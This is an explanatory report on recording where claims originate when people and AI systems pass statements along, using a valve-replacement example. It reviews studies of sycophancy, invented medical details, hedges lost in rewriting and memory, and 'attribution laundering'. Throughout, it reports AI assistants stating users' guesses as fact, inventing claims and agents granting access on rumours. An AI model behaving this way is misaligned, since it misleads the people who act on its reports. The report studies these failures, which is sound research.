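# Tracking Who Originated Each Claim in Human-AI Decisions

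## What it means to originate a claim in a human-AI decision

Claim tracking is the practice of recording where a statement entered a decision and what happened to it before someone acted on it. It is needed when people and AI systems write for one another, because an AI system can restate a person's unverified remark as a finding. A *claim* here is a statement that can be true or false and that someone may act on. A *decision chain* is the sequence of people, AI systems and documents that claims pass through before someone acts.

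Suppose an engineer tells an AI assistant at the end of a shift, "I think the valve was replaced in May." The assistant drafts the handover report for the next shift and writes, "The valve was replaced in May." A maintenance dashboard copies that sentence. A manager also copies it into an email, then cancels an inspection of the valve. Nobody in the chain has lied, but nobody has looked at the valve or the paperwork either.

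### Four roles in a decision chain

The engineer is the *originator*, the person, AI system, document or instrument that first introduced a claim into the chain. Who counts as the originator depends on the chain. The engineer may have heard about the valve from a contractor over lunch, and anyone who learned of that conversation could extend the chain back one step. An originator is therefore not always what historians would call a primary source. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard model for recording provenance (where data or a claim came from and what happened to it), reserves that term for something produced at the time by an agent with direct experience of the topic. A work order that a technician signed in May would qualify, but a recollection that begins with "I think" probably would not.

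The assistant and the dashboard are *restaters*, meaning that they pass a claim on, in the same or different words, without adding evidence for it. The condition about evidence matters more than the wording. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish reports that relay an existing observation from reports that introduce a new one in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They build pairs of reports that have the same author and stated outcome and differ only in this respect. The valve sentence could belong to such a pair. If the assistant had found the technician's work order in the maintenance database and then written "The valve was replaced in May," it would have added evidence, and its sentence would deserve more weight than the engineer's remark, even though the dashboard would show the same sentence in both cases.

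An *endorser* vouches for a claim and agrees to answer for it, whoever originated it. According to philosophers of language, a speaker who makes a full assertion becomes open to criticism if the claim is false and takes on a duty to defend it when challenged. The engineer's "I think" weakens both commitments. The assistant's sentence has the form of a full assertion, but whether an AI system can take on such commitments is disputed. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss the possibility that people use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which count as assertions by a human on whose behalf the system writes. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects a common answer of this kind, that a chatbot's owners are responsible for what it produces. It argues that people cannot make sense of their exchanges with chatbots without attributing the speech to the chatbots themselves, so either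 the notion of responsibility must broaden or the output is not real speech. The proxy view is also awkward in the valve case, because if the handover report counts as the engineer's assertion, the engineer has now flatly asserted something they had only said they thought.

A supervisor who signed the handover report would clearly be endorsing the claim, despite not having originated it or chosen its words. The example has no such signature, and the closest thing to one is the manager's email. Whether the manager endorses the claim there depends on the phrasing and on the plant's customs. A manager who writes "I can confirm" vouches for the claim, while one who writes "according to the handover report" only passes it along. Copying the sentence without comment falls somewhere in between. A chain can end in a decision without anyone in it having agreed to answer for the claim.

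The manager is in any case the *decision-maker*, the participant who acts on the claim, and is also a restater. Other combinations are just as common. If the engineer had been authorized to cancel the inspection and had done so after reading the handover report, the engineer would have been both originator and decision-maker, acting on their own guess after the assistant had removed the "I think."

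The sociologist Erving Goffman similarly divided the everyday idea of a speaker into separate roles. *Participation* (2004), a chapter in a handbook of linguistic anthropology, explains that in his scheme the *animator* produces the talk, the *author* constructs the words, and the *principal* is socially responsible for what the talk conveys. (A fourth category, the *figure*, is a character whom the talk depicts.) According to the EMCA Wiki, a reference site for conversation analysis, one speaker is commonly animator, author and principal at once but can also signal that the words or sentiments belong to someone else. Goffman's principal is close to an endorser, but his author is not the same as an originator. In the valve example, the assistant is the author of the sentence in the report because it composed the words, but the claim came from the engineer. The scheme has no role for a decision-maker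 because it divides up the speaker.

### Content, strength and named source

A claim has three properties that can change independently as it moves along a chain. Its *content* is what must be the case for it to be true. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) writes this as a triple, c = (s, a, v), for subject, attribute and value; the valve claim would be (the valve, month of replacement, May). Its *strength* is how firmly it is worded, and a *hedge* such as "may" or "I think" reduces it. Its *named source* is whoever the wording credits.

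When deciding about an inspection, it makes sense to treat the engineer's remark, "I think the valve was replaced in May," and the sentence in the report as one claim at two strengths, because a single work order would confirm or refute both. This means choosing to place the hedge outside the content. One could object that the remark, read literally, describes the engineer's state of mind and would be true even if no one had touched the valve for ten years, but the manager has no interest in what the remark says about the engineer.

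The table starts from a faithful version of the engineer's remark and shows what happens when a restater alters it.

| Version | Content | Strength | Named source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The engineer thinks the valve was replaced in May." | May | Hedged | The engineer |
| "The engineer thinks the valve was replaced in March." | **March** | Hedged | The engineer |
| "The engineer confirmed that the valve was replaced in May." | May | **Flat** | The engineer |
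| "Maintenance records suggest the valve was replaced in May." | May | Hedged | **Maintenance records** |
| "The valve was replaced in May." | May | **Flat** | **None** |

The last row is what the assistant wrote. Deleting "I think" removed both the hedge and the source in a single edit, so it is easy to overlook that two things changed. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) makes this point about memory software, which rewrites conversation into stored "facts" for an AI system to use later. To separate the two changes, Kwon words one false claim about a person's access rights in several ways, including a flat statement with a source ("a user states"), a hedged statement without one ("probably"), and a hedged statement with one ("a user thinks").

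If the properties are separate, a record can store them separately. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes a format with one field each for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date at which it held. The date field would also help in the valve case, since "in May" means something different a year later. Kwon compares the format to the grammar of many natural languages, which requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English leaves this to optional words, so someone restating a claim can drop them and the sentence will still look complete.

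Changes of content raise a further difficulty, which is that at some point the claim is no longer the same claim. Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, represent the history of a claim as a graph in which each node is a source together with its statement, and each link runs from an earlier statement to a later one that it influenced. They label the links by type:

- *identical*, where one source quotes another, as the dashboard quotes the report;
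- *paraphrased*, where a source describes the same statement in different words;
- *textually entailed*, where the earlier statement supports the later one, as "replaced in May" supports "replaced this year";
- *motivated*, where the earlier statement merely prompted the later one, or provoked a contradiction of it.

Their running example is a rumour that Facebook would soon charge its users. Fact-checkers traced it to a website's remark that Facebook could cease to exist unless it dealt with its rising costs, which has a different meaning. Under the definitions used here, the remark only triggered the rumour, and whoever first turned it into a plan to charge fees originated a new claim. Similarly, a manager who reads the dashboard and writes "the valve is in good condition" has originated a claim, because a valve replaced in May may not be in good condition in the autumn.

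### Origin, truth and responsibility

When people discuss the claim about the valve, they tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: who made it first, whether it is true, and who should be held responsible for cancelling the inspection.

A complete record leading from the manager's email back to the engineer would prove that the engineer made the remark, but not that the remark was true. A technician who opens the housing and finds a new valve has confirmed the claim without learning where it came from. Scholars of hadith, the reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds, separated these two questions many centuries ago. They attached to each report its full chain of transmitters and graded every transmitter for integrity and precision. They still examined the text itself, because a text can be defective even when its chain is sound. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja,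 2026) adapts this method to AI systems and defines a "narrator" as anything that originates, transforms or transmits a claim. The engineer, the assistant and the dashboard would all be narrators, each with its own grade.

Software can blur the difference between where a claim came from and whether it is true by giving the claim the standing of the place where it appears. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) uses "semantic laundering" for cases in which a proposition gains standing by passing through a tool or an "expert" model that contributes no relevant inference. The dashboard is a small example, since it looks official but copied a sentence. Similarly, *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) holds that an AI agent with long-term memory is not entitled to assert an unverified statement as part of its own history just because it stored or retrieved that statement.

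Knowing a claim's origin still helps a doubtful reader judge whether it is true, because the reader can see whom to ask and which statements are copies. Citation studies such as *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) explain how a claim can gain authority from the pattern of references to it. One way is citation laundering, in which documents make a weak claim look established by citing one another. Data lineage is the record of which inputs each output in a data system came from, and it can be used to find everything that depends on the engineer's remark if the remark proves wrong.

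Responsibility is also separate from origination. The manager cancelled an inspection based on an unchecked sentence, which was equally risky whether or not the valve was new. If the claim was false, the engineer who originated it is not automatically to blame, since the engineer hedged and may not have known that an inspection depended on the answer.

Established vocabularies do not always separate responsibility for a claim from its origin. Moreau and Missier use attribution to mean ascribing a thing to an agent, and the agent thereby bears some responsibility for the thing's existence. This report uses *source attribution* more narrowly, to mean saying who made a claim. Moreau and Missier's model also leaves open how much responsibility each agent bears when, in one of their examples, a student acts on behalf of a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university.

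Courts have trouble with the same boundary. The legal scholar Andrea Roth observes in *Machine Testimony* that when a litigant offers a human assertion as proof of what it states, the law provides safeguards, such as the hearsay rule, to help a jury assess the source's credibility. The law is confused about information that a machine conveys, and courts variously treat it as hearsay, as physical evidence or as a method behind a human expert's opinion. A handover report that rewords an engineer's remark would be a hard case because it expresses a human assertion in a machine's words.

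Accident investigation shows how to study causes without assigning fault. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the United Nations aviation agency's rules for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes blame and liability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Such a person is likely to be blamed when no one has asked what caused an outcome separately from who was at fault.

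### Restated beliefs and invented claims

If the valve turns out to be twelve years old, the mistaken belief will have originated with the engineer, though someone at the plant will probably say that the AI made it up. The assistant was still at fault for stating as certain what the engineer had said tentatively.

If the handover report also contained the sentence "The new valve passed its pressure test," although no one had mentioned a test and the assistant had consulted no document about one, the assistant would be the originator. The record would show that the assistant had invented the claim, though the sentence might well look no different from the others in the report. Knowing who originated a claim helps a colleague decide how to investigate it. They can ask the engineer why they thought of May, and may learn that the engineer had confused this valve with its neighbour. There is nobody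 to ask about the pressure test, so it is more useful to investigate how the system came to produce the sentence.

*Truth for Believable AI* separates these cases by labelling each claim according to the route that produced it: the model's own parameters, a store of retrieved documents, a rule for deriving one claim from others, or a statement by the user in the current session. The software assigns the label by recording which route ran, rather than guessing from the text afterwards. The paper concedes that the boundary between what a model holds in its parameters and what it infers is ambiguous. A sentence can also combine claims from different sources. If the engineer says "May" and the report reads "12 May," the engineer originated the month and the assistant originated the day, so a single label for the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

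A person's claim can be wrongly credited to an AI, and an AI's claim to a person. A manager who tells a colleague that "the system found the valve was new" credits a machine with a person's belief, which hides the one participant who could explain it. *Dead Cognitions* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for the reverse error, in which a model credits the user with an idea the model produced. For example, the assistant might write, "As you pointed out, the seal was replaced as well," to an engineer who never mentioned a seal. If the engineer lets this pass, the next report can cite them as the source, and anyone who checks will go to someone who knows nothing about the seal and may not correct the record. According to *Dead Cognitions*, users who are credited in this way gradually lose the ability to tell their own ideas that the AI helped refine from the AI's ideas that it presented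 as theirs.

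## How AI restatement turns a user's belief into a stated fact

The assistant turned "I think the valve was replaced in May" into "The valve was replaced in May" in two steps. In the first, *uptake*, it accepted the engineer's remark as material for a report without checking it. In the second, rewriting, it dropped "I think." Either step can happen without the other. An assistant that accepted the claim could still have written "The engineer thinks the valve was replaced in May," and an assistant with evidence against the claim could still have dropped "I think" while shortening the text.

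### Agreement with a stated opinion

Most research on uptake concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. The usual test adds a false opinion to a question with a known answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, and placed before each one a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. Seven small open models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

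These figures count every match with the user, even on questions the model did not know how to answer. A model that guessed at random among four options would match the user a quarter of the time. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this problem by testing a model only on questions it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If a model can subtract 12 from 18 but agrees with a user who believes the answer is 5, the user's remark clearly changed the model's answer.

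The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed. When Wang and colleagues had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, agreement varied by no more than 4.4% within any model. Writing "I believe" instead of "they believe" had a larger effect, producing 13.6% more agreement on average. The models therefore responded to the user having an opinion, but barely to the claimed expertise that would have helped them judge it. They would have agreed with a trainee's guess about the valve about as often as with a senior engineer's recollection.

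The researchers also checked which answer two of the models favoured after each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer became the favoured one around layer 19. When the researchers copied the internal state from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, agreement with the user fell by 36%. The reverse swap produced agreement with an opinion that was not in the prompt. These results suggest that the opinion changed how the model arrived at its answer, and that the model did not first reach the right answer internally and then output the user's.

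All seven models are far weaker than those in common use in late 2026, so the 63.7% should not be applied to current assistants. A model's sycophancy rate also depends on how the prompt is framed, so the rate means little without the prompt that produced it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one.

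### Invented details in medical questions

People often state false beliefs without marking them as beliefs. A doctor who misremembers the name of a test, for example, will simply use the wrong name. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models respond to false details, using 300 simulated patient cases that each contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or condition. Physicians validated the cases. Each model received every case under default settings, with a warning, and with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, which produced 5,400 outputs. An output counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

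The models elaborated on something non-existent in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, but a warning lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the warning was a single line reminding the model that the information it had received might be inaccurate. It is encouraging that one line helped this much, but the models still made the error in over two fifths of cases.

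When a user asks about an invented syndrome and the model recommends a treatment, the answer combines the user's claim that the syndrome exists with the model's claim about how to treat it. A colleague who later discovers that the treatment is baseless and blames the model may still leave the syndrome in the patient's notes.

Omar and colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. It ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. Existing safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. Eyal Klang, a senior author, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that how a claim is written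 affects these models more than whether it is correct. If that holds outside medicine, then once one assistant has reworded a tentative remark in the confident style of a report, the next assistant is more likely to accept it.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, 100 orthodontic questions in May and June 2026. Forty-five mentioned something that does not exist. Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained some hallucination, most often a citation that the researchers could not verify, but only 13.0% contained an error that could alter a patient's treatment. The models differed widely on the first measure (73% to 100%) and much less on the second (10% to 16%). The researchers devised the severity scale themselves, and it did not count a response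 as describing a fabricated protocol if the response included a hedge, even when it described the invented protocol at length.

### Telling a belief from a fact

To track who originated each claim, an assistant must be able to record that the engineer believes something without adopting or rejecting the belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark to test this kind of ability. In one of its tasks, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, however absurd X is.

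Models often got this wrong when the user's belief was false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, a later paper, used KaBLE to test 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. The leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine* lists 80.7% on third-person tasks and 54.4% on first-person ones.

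This looks like the opposite of sycophancy, since the models were too reluctant to go along with the user. To find the cause, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models, including the 2026 family Qwen 3.5, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe," accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember," but with "I seriously doubt," accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

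The models' written reasoning suggested why. In 43% of a sample, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, which was not the question. When the claim was false, these responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think." Telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%. The models were evidently able to report a belief but tended to judge the claim instead. The experiment did not include closed frontier models, so it is unknown whether they share this weakness.

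A model may have learned from its training data that a claim about astronomy is false, but it will have learned nothing about one valve at one plant, so it has no answer of its own to compare with the engineer's. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* defines sycophancy as requiring the model to contradict the answer it would otherwise give, so accepting the engineer's claim is not sycophancy by that definition. The same default that leads a model to treat "Do I believe X?" as "Is X true?" could still lead it to record "I think X" as "X" when it has no information that contradicts X. No experiment described here tests that directly.

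### When moving toward the user's view is reasonable

The engineer works at the plant, and an assistant that ignored their remarks would be useless. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate reasonable agreement from sycophancy using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim X after evidence E arrives:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

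Suppose the maintenance schedule suggests a 30% chance that someone replaced the valve in May, and the engineer would make this remark 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The probability after the remark is then (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. An assistant that raises its estimate from 30% to 63% has treated the remark as evidence, but the remark doesn't justify raising it to 95%. If the assistant writes "The valve was replaced in May", it gives readers the impression that the claim is nearly certain, whatever its own estimate was.

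BASIL measures sycophancy by asking a model for the probability of an outcome in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains evidence but nobody's opinion. In the second, a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and in the third, the user believes it. The measure is the change in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, between the second and third conditions. The reasoning is that a stranger's opinion and the user's should count equally as evidence, so any additional movement toward the user's belief must have another cause.

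The differences between models were large. Replacing a third party's opinion with the user's moved Llama 3.2 1B by 1.163, which, using natural logarithms, is enough to raise a probability from 50% to about 76%. The same change moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.069, enough to raise 50% to just under 52%. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.398 between the first condition and the third, but only 0.075 of this came from the opinion being the user's, so a test without the third party would have made it look about five times as sycophantic.

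The comparison is fair for the tasks that Atwell and colleagues chose, because the user has no special access to the answer. Those tasks were forecasting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was culturally acceptable. The comparison would be less fair at the plant. Someone who was on shift in May knows more about the valve than a stranger, so a model that gave their word more weight would be reasoning well but would score as sycophantic.

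A second measure compares the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's earlier estimates. Researchers can apply it to moral questions because it does not require a known correct answer. Sycophancy increased the gap between the two probabilities when the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence. It usually reduced the gap when the model had reacted too weakly, but only because the model deferred to the user, not because it used the evidence better. The Bayesian answer accounts for the separate evidence but not for the user's opinion, so this measure cannot show how much weight an informed user's opinion deserved.

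Training can reduce a model's special treatment of users without making it sceptical in general. After Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, the user-specific shift fell from 1.163 to 0.120. The shift toward third parties rose from slightly negative to 0.657, so the retrained model deferred to third parties almost as much as to the user.

Restating a user's belief also affects the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict, so an engineer may become more confident in a guess after an AI's report repeats it.

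### Changes of certainty in rewriting

An assistant that weighs the engineer's remark correctly may still change how certain it sounds when restating it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how often models change the certainty of a text while rewriting it. In one example, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B attributes the finding to the disease.

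Their measure, *certainty distortion*, is the share of rewrites that express a different degree of certainty from the original. If c(x) is the certainty that a text expresses, the difference for one pair is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original),

and distortion has occurred whenever δ is not zero. Because scoring a text's certainty in isolation proved unreliable, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. It saw them as "Text A" and "Text B," without knowing which was the original, and chose on a five-point scale which one stated the main finding with greater certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed. If the two verdicts agreed in direction but differed in size, the researchers used the milder one, and if they disagreed in direction, the pair counted as a tie.

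To check this judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The correlation with the group's average view was 0.47 for the model's verdicts and 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person at this task.

Five smaller models, rewriting one sentence at a time, changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of scientific findings when asked to paraphrase them, and of 44.3% to 75.3% when asked to write them up as newspaper reporting. Rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports, at 24.3% to 38.3% when paraphrasing and 12.5% to 26.8% when simplifying for patients. The rate was 23.9% for the news versions of the same scientific findings that journalists had published, but the comparison is loose because the journalists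 had other aims and more context.

Rewriting also weakens some claims. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that became stronger and weaker for the eight models Belem and colleagues used to study the effect of model size. The figures for weaker claims come from subtracting the stronger share from the total.

| Model | Science news: stronger | Science news: weaker | Radiology paraphrase: stronger | Radiology paraphrase: weaker |
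|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Strengthening is more common overall, but GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening also causes problems. If an AI restates a technician's signed work order as "the valve appears to have been replaced," somebody may repeat an inspection unnecessarily.

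Models also change hedged and confident originals differently, which the averages don't show. A hedged sentence, such as "I think the valve was replaced in May", has more room to become stronger, and a confident one has more room to become weaker, so if models made errors at random, the two changes should roughly balance. For scientific findings, four of the five smaller models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, while models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

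A model's belief in a claim seems to have little bearing on how firmly it restates that claim. When the researchers asked models for their views on the scientific claims, those views had almost no correlation with the direction of distortion (about −0.1). This is a good reason to treat uptake and rewriting as separate steps. Style may explain more of the distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to use phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered," whereas GPT-5.4 nano usually kept the original's "We find." An assistant that has learned the usual style of handover reports might drop "I think" because such reports seldom contain it.

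When models paraphrased their own output five times, the certainty of scientific findings changed mostly in the first round and then settled, but radiology claims kept getting stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became weaker stayed roughly flat. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many words marking uncertainty as the scientific findings, which leaves more for later rounds to remove, but the experiment did not establish that this was the cause.

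Belem and colleagues found that instructions only partly helped. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original's certainty reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty made strengthening and weakening about equally common, so the average certainty was nearly right, but around 40% of individual rewrites were still wrong. These errors cancel out only across many rewrites, which doesn't help someone reading a single handover report.

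A smaller share of claims changed in longer documents, at 15.0% to 24.8% for academic abstracts and 2.0% to 5.0% for radiology reports. Changes in the abstracts increased certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they reduced it. The researchers have validated their scoring against human judgments for sentences, but not for whole documents.

### Hearsay in summaries and AI memory

Rewriting can also make a claim harder to trace to its source. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports 2023 experiments comparing summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote freely with summaries in which it only paraphrased sentences extracted by another program. When software suggested matching source sentences, analysts found full support more often for the paraphrased extracts than for the freely written summaries. The comparison somewhat favoured the extracts because the software had fewer sentences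 to search.

The problem is more serious when an AI agent stores the rewritten text and discards the conversation. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses the term *factwashing* for a rewrite that keeps a claim but removes what made it checkable, such as who said it or how sure they were. In the paper's example, someone tells an agent about a rumour that Alice was promoted that morning. The agent stores a memory that she became an administrator on a specific date, and later grants her access she was never entitled to.

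Kwon examined 20 faulty memory entries from conversations written to contain hearsay and found that 11 (55%) were faulty because they had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on scope. Of 29 faulty entries from business emails, only 2 (7%) had this cause. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. For example, an email asking Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report became a memory that the two worked together in logistics. Removing hedges may therefore be a bigger problem in workplaces where people pass more hearsay to the system.

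The 55% refers only to faulty entries, so it is not the rate at which memory software loses hedges. Kwon's later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer*, drops one qualifying word and reports the figure as the share of all entries drawn from hearsay, which is a considerably stronger claim.

*FACTWASH* also tested mem0, a widely available memory program, with ten pieces of hedged hearsay. mem0 stored eight of them, and Kwon's checking tool flagged five of the eight. For example, mem0 stored "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" as a statement that Alice became an administrator around late July or early August 2026, removing the hearsay and inventing a date. The tool also wrongly flagged one of five confident statements. Because the sample is so small, the true share of stored hearsay that the tool would flag could be from about 31% to 86%.

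An agent that reads such memories later may not look for a source. In the experiments in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence*, agents granted access based on false claims whether the claim had a source, had none or cited a forged "system of record." They responded to confident wording. Adding "reportedly" to a claim hardly helped, since most models still acted on it as if it were a flat statement. An "unverified" tag had no effect, and telling agents not to trust the memory made them refer even correct entries to a human. Agents made correct decisions again when given a second source that recorded the right information.

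### Which markings survive compression

Memory software has to shorten text, and optional words such as hedges are easy to cut. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* tested whether the way a note marks uncertainty affects whether that uncertainty survives the shortening. Each of 60 claims appeared in two notes that gave the same information about its source and certainty in different forms. For the valve claim, the first note would read "The valve was replaced in May (per the engineer; unverified)." The second would put the source and certainty on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model compressed each note along with several unrelated ones, and then a model that had not seen the original judged whether the stored claim was still qualified, had become a bare fact or was missing.

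Both models kept the qualification more often when it was in labelled fields than when it was in brackets. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test, and found almost the same difference with Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%. In one of the tightest conditions, where Haiku had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it stored 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled ones as unqualified facts. About half the claims in either form were missing from memory in that condition.

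Kwon changed one feature of the note at a time to separate the possible reasons. The table shows the resulting change in how often the qualification survived, in percentage points.

| Change to the note | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the information out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Writing it as full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Padding the note with irrelevant words | +0.8 | −10.3 |

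Labels helped both models, but added length did not. The apparent harm from padding on Sonnet is doubtful because scoring without a model gave the opposite result. Using full sentences helped one model more than any other single change but barely helped the other, so a developer would need to test a format on the model that will do the compressing.

The fields failed most often when sources disagreed. If the engineer said May and the contractor said March, a single SOURCE line would have to hold both attributions, and the compressor would treat it much like a bracketed aside. Asking a model to repair its notes before compression did not work either. In a pilot with ten sessions, the model restored missing qualifications in eight notes, but the final result did not improve in any of them.

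### What automatic scoring can miss

Most of these percentages come from software that compares two texts and tends to make certain kinds of mistakes. The simplest method searches for words from a list. In tests on text annotated by other researchers, Kwon found that a list caught 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, because there are so many ways to signal doubt or credit a source. It caught 29% of phrasings chosen to fall outside the list. If the engineer had said "My sense is the valve was done in May," a word list could easily have missed the hedge, so the software would not have detected its loss in the AI's restatement.

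A language model recognizes more phrasings than a word-based tool but may not flag the loss of a hedge or source. Kwon asked two models whether stored memories would mislead a later reader. On 44 real entries, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% of the misleading ones and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. The word-based tool caught 95%, but about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. When the models missed an entry, their stated reason was that the memory preserved the core fact. By that standard, the assistant's sentence about the valve is fine because it keeps the valve, the replacement and the month. The judge in *From 'May' to 'Is'* avoids this mistake because it is instructed to identify the more certain text, but its single score does not show whether a change came from a lost hedge or a lost source.

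Scoring can also err in a consistent direction. One scorer in *Explicit, Not Longer* counted a hedge as lost when "unconfirmed" became "pending confirmation." Another required the judging model's reply to follow a strict format, and discarded the reply when a memory contained two signs of uncertainty. The discarded replies were for the clearest successes, mostly from the bracketed notes, and losing them made the advantage of labelled fields look like 9.3 points instead of 4.0 in an early version of the experiment. Human labelling is only a partial remedy. Kwon, the only labeller for the email entries in *FACTWASH*, relabelled 40 of them and matched the first labels on 28.

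Finally, the result depends on which two texts the software compares. It can detect the missing "I think" by comparing the handover report with the engineer's remark, but not by comparing the dashboard with the handover report, because the dashboard copied the report's sentence exactly.

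## Why a repeated claim is mistaken for independent confirmation

By the time the manager decides about the inspection, the valve claim is in the handover report and on the dashboard, and the engineer will probably repeat it if asked. Agreement among three sources normally makes a claim more believable, but here the claim in the report and on the dashboard came from the engineer. The manager therefore has only one *independent source*, meaning a source whose statement does not depend on another source already counted.

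### What a repetition adds

Bayes' rule shows how large the resulting error can be, and it is easiest to use in odds form. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

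The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the manager starts out 50% confident in the claim, and the engineer is right about such things 70% of the time. The engineer would say "May" in 70% of cases if the claim were true and in 30% if it were false. The ratio is 7/3, so the manager's confidence should rise to 70%.

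The manager then reads the assistant's report. The engineer's remark is already in the calculation, so the report's weight depends on how often the assistant would repeat the remark if it were true, compared with how often it would repeat it if it were false. An assistant that just writes up what it hears would repeat it equally often in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the claim stays at 70%. A manager who takes the assistant for a separate source that is right 90% of the time will instead multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The odds become 21 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Counting the dashboard in the same way raises the probability to 99.5%, although the only evidence is still the engineer's one hesitant remark.

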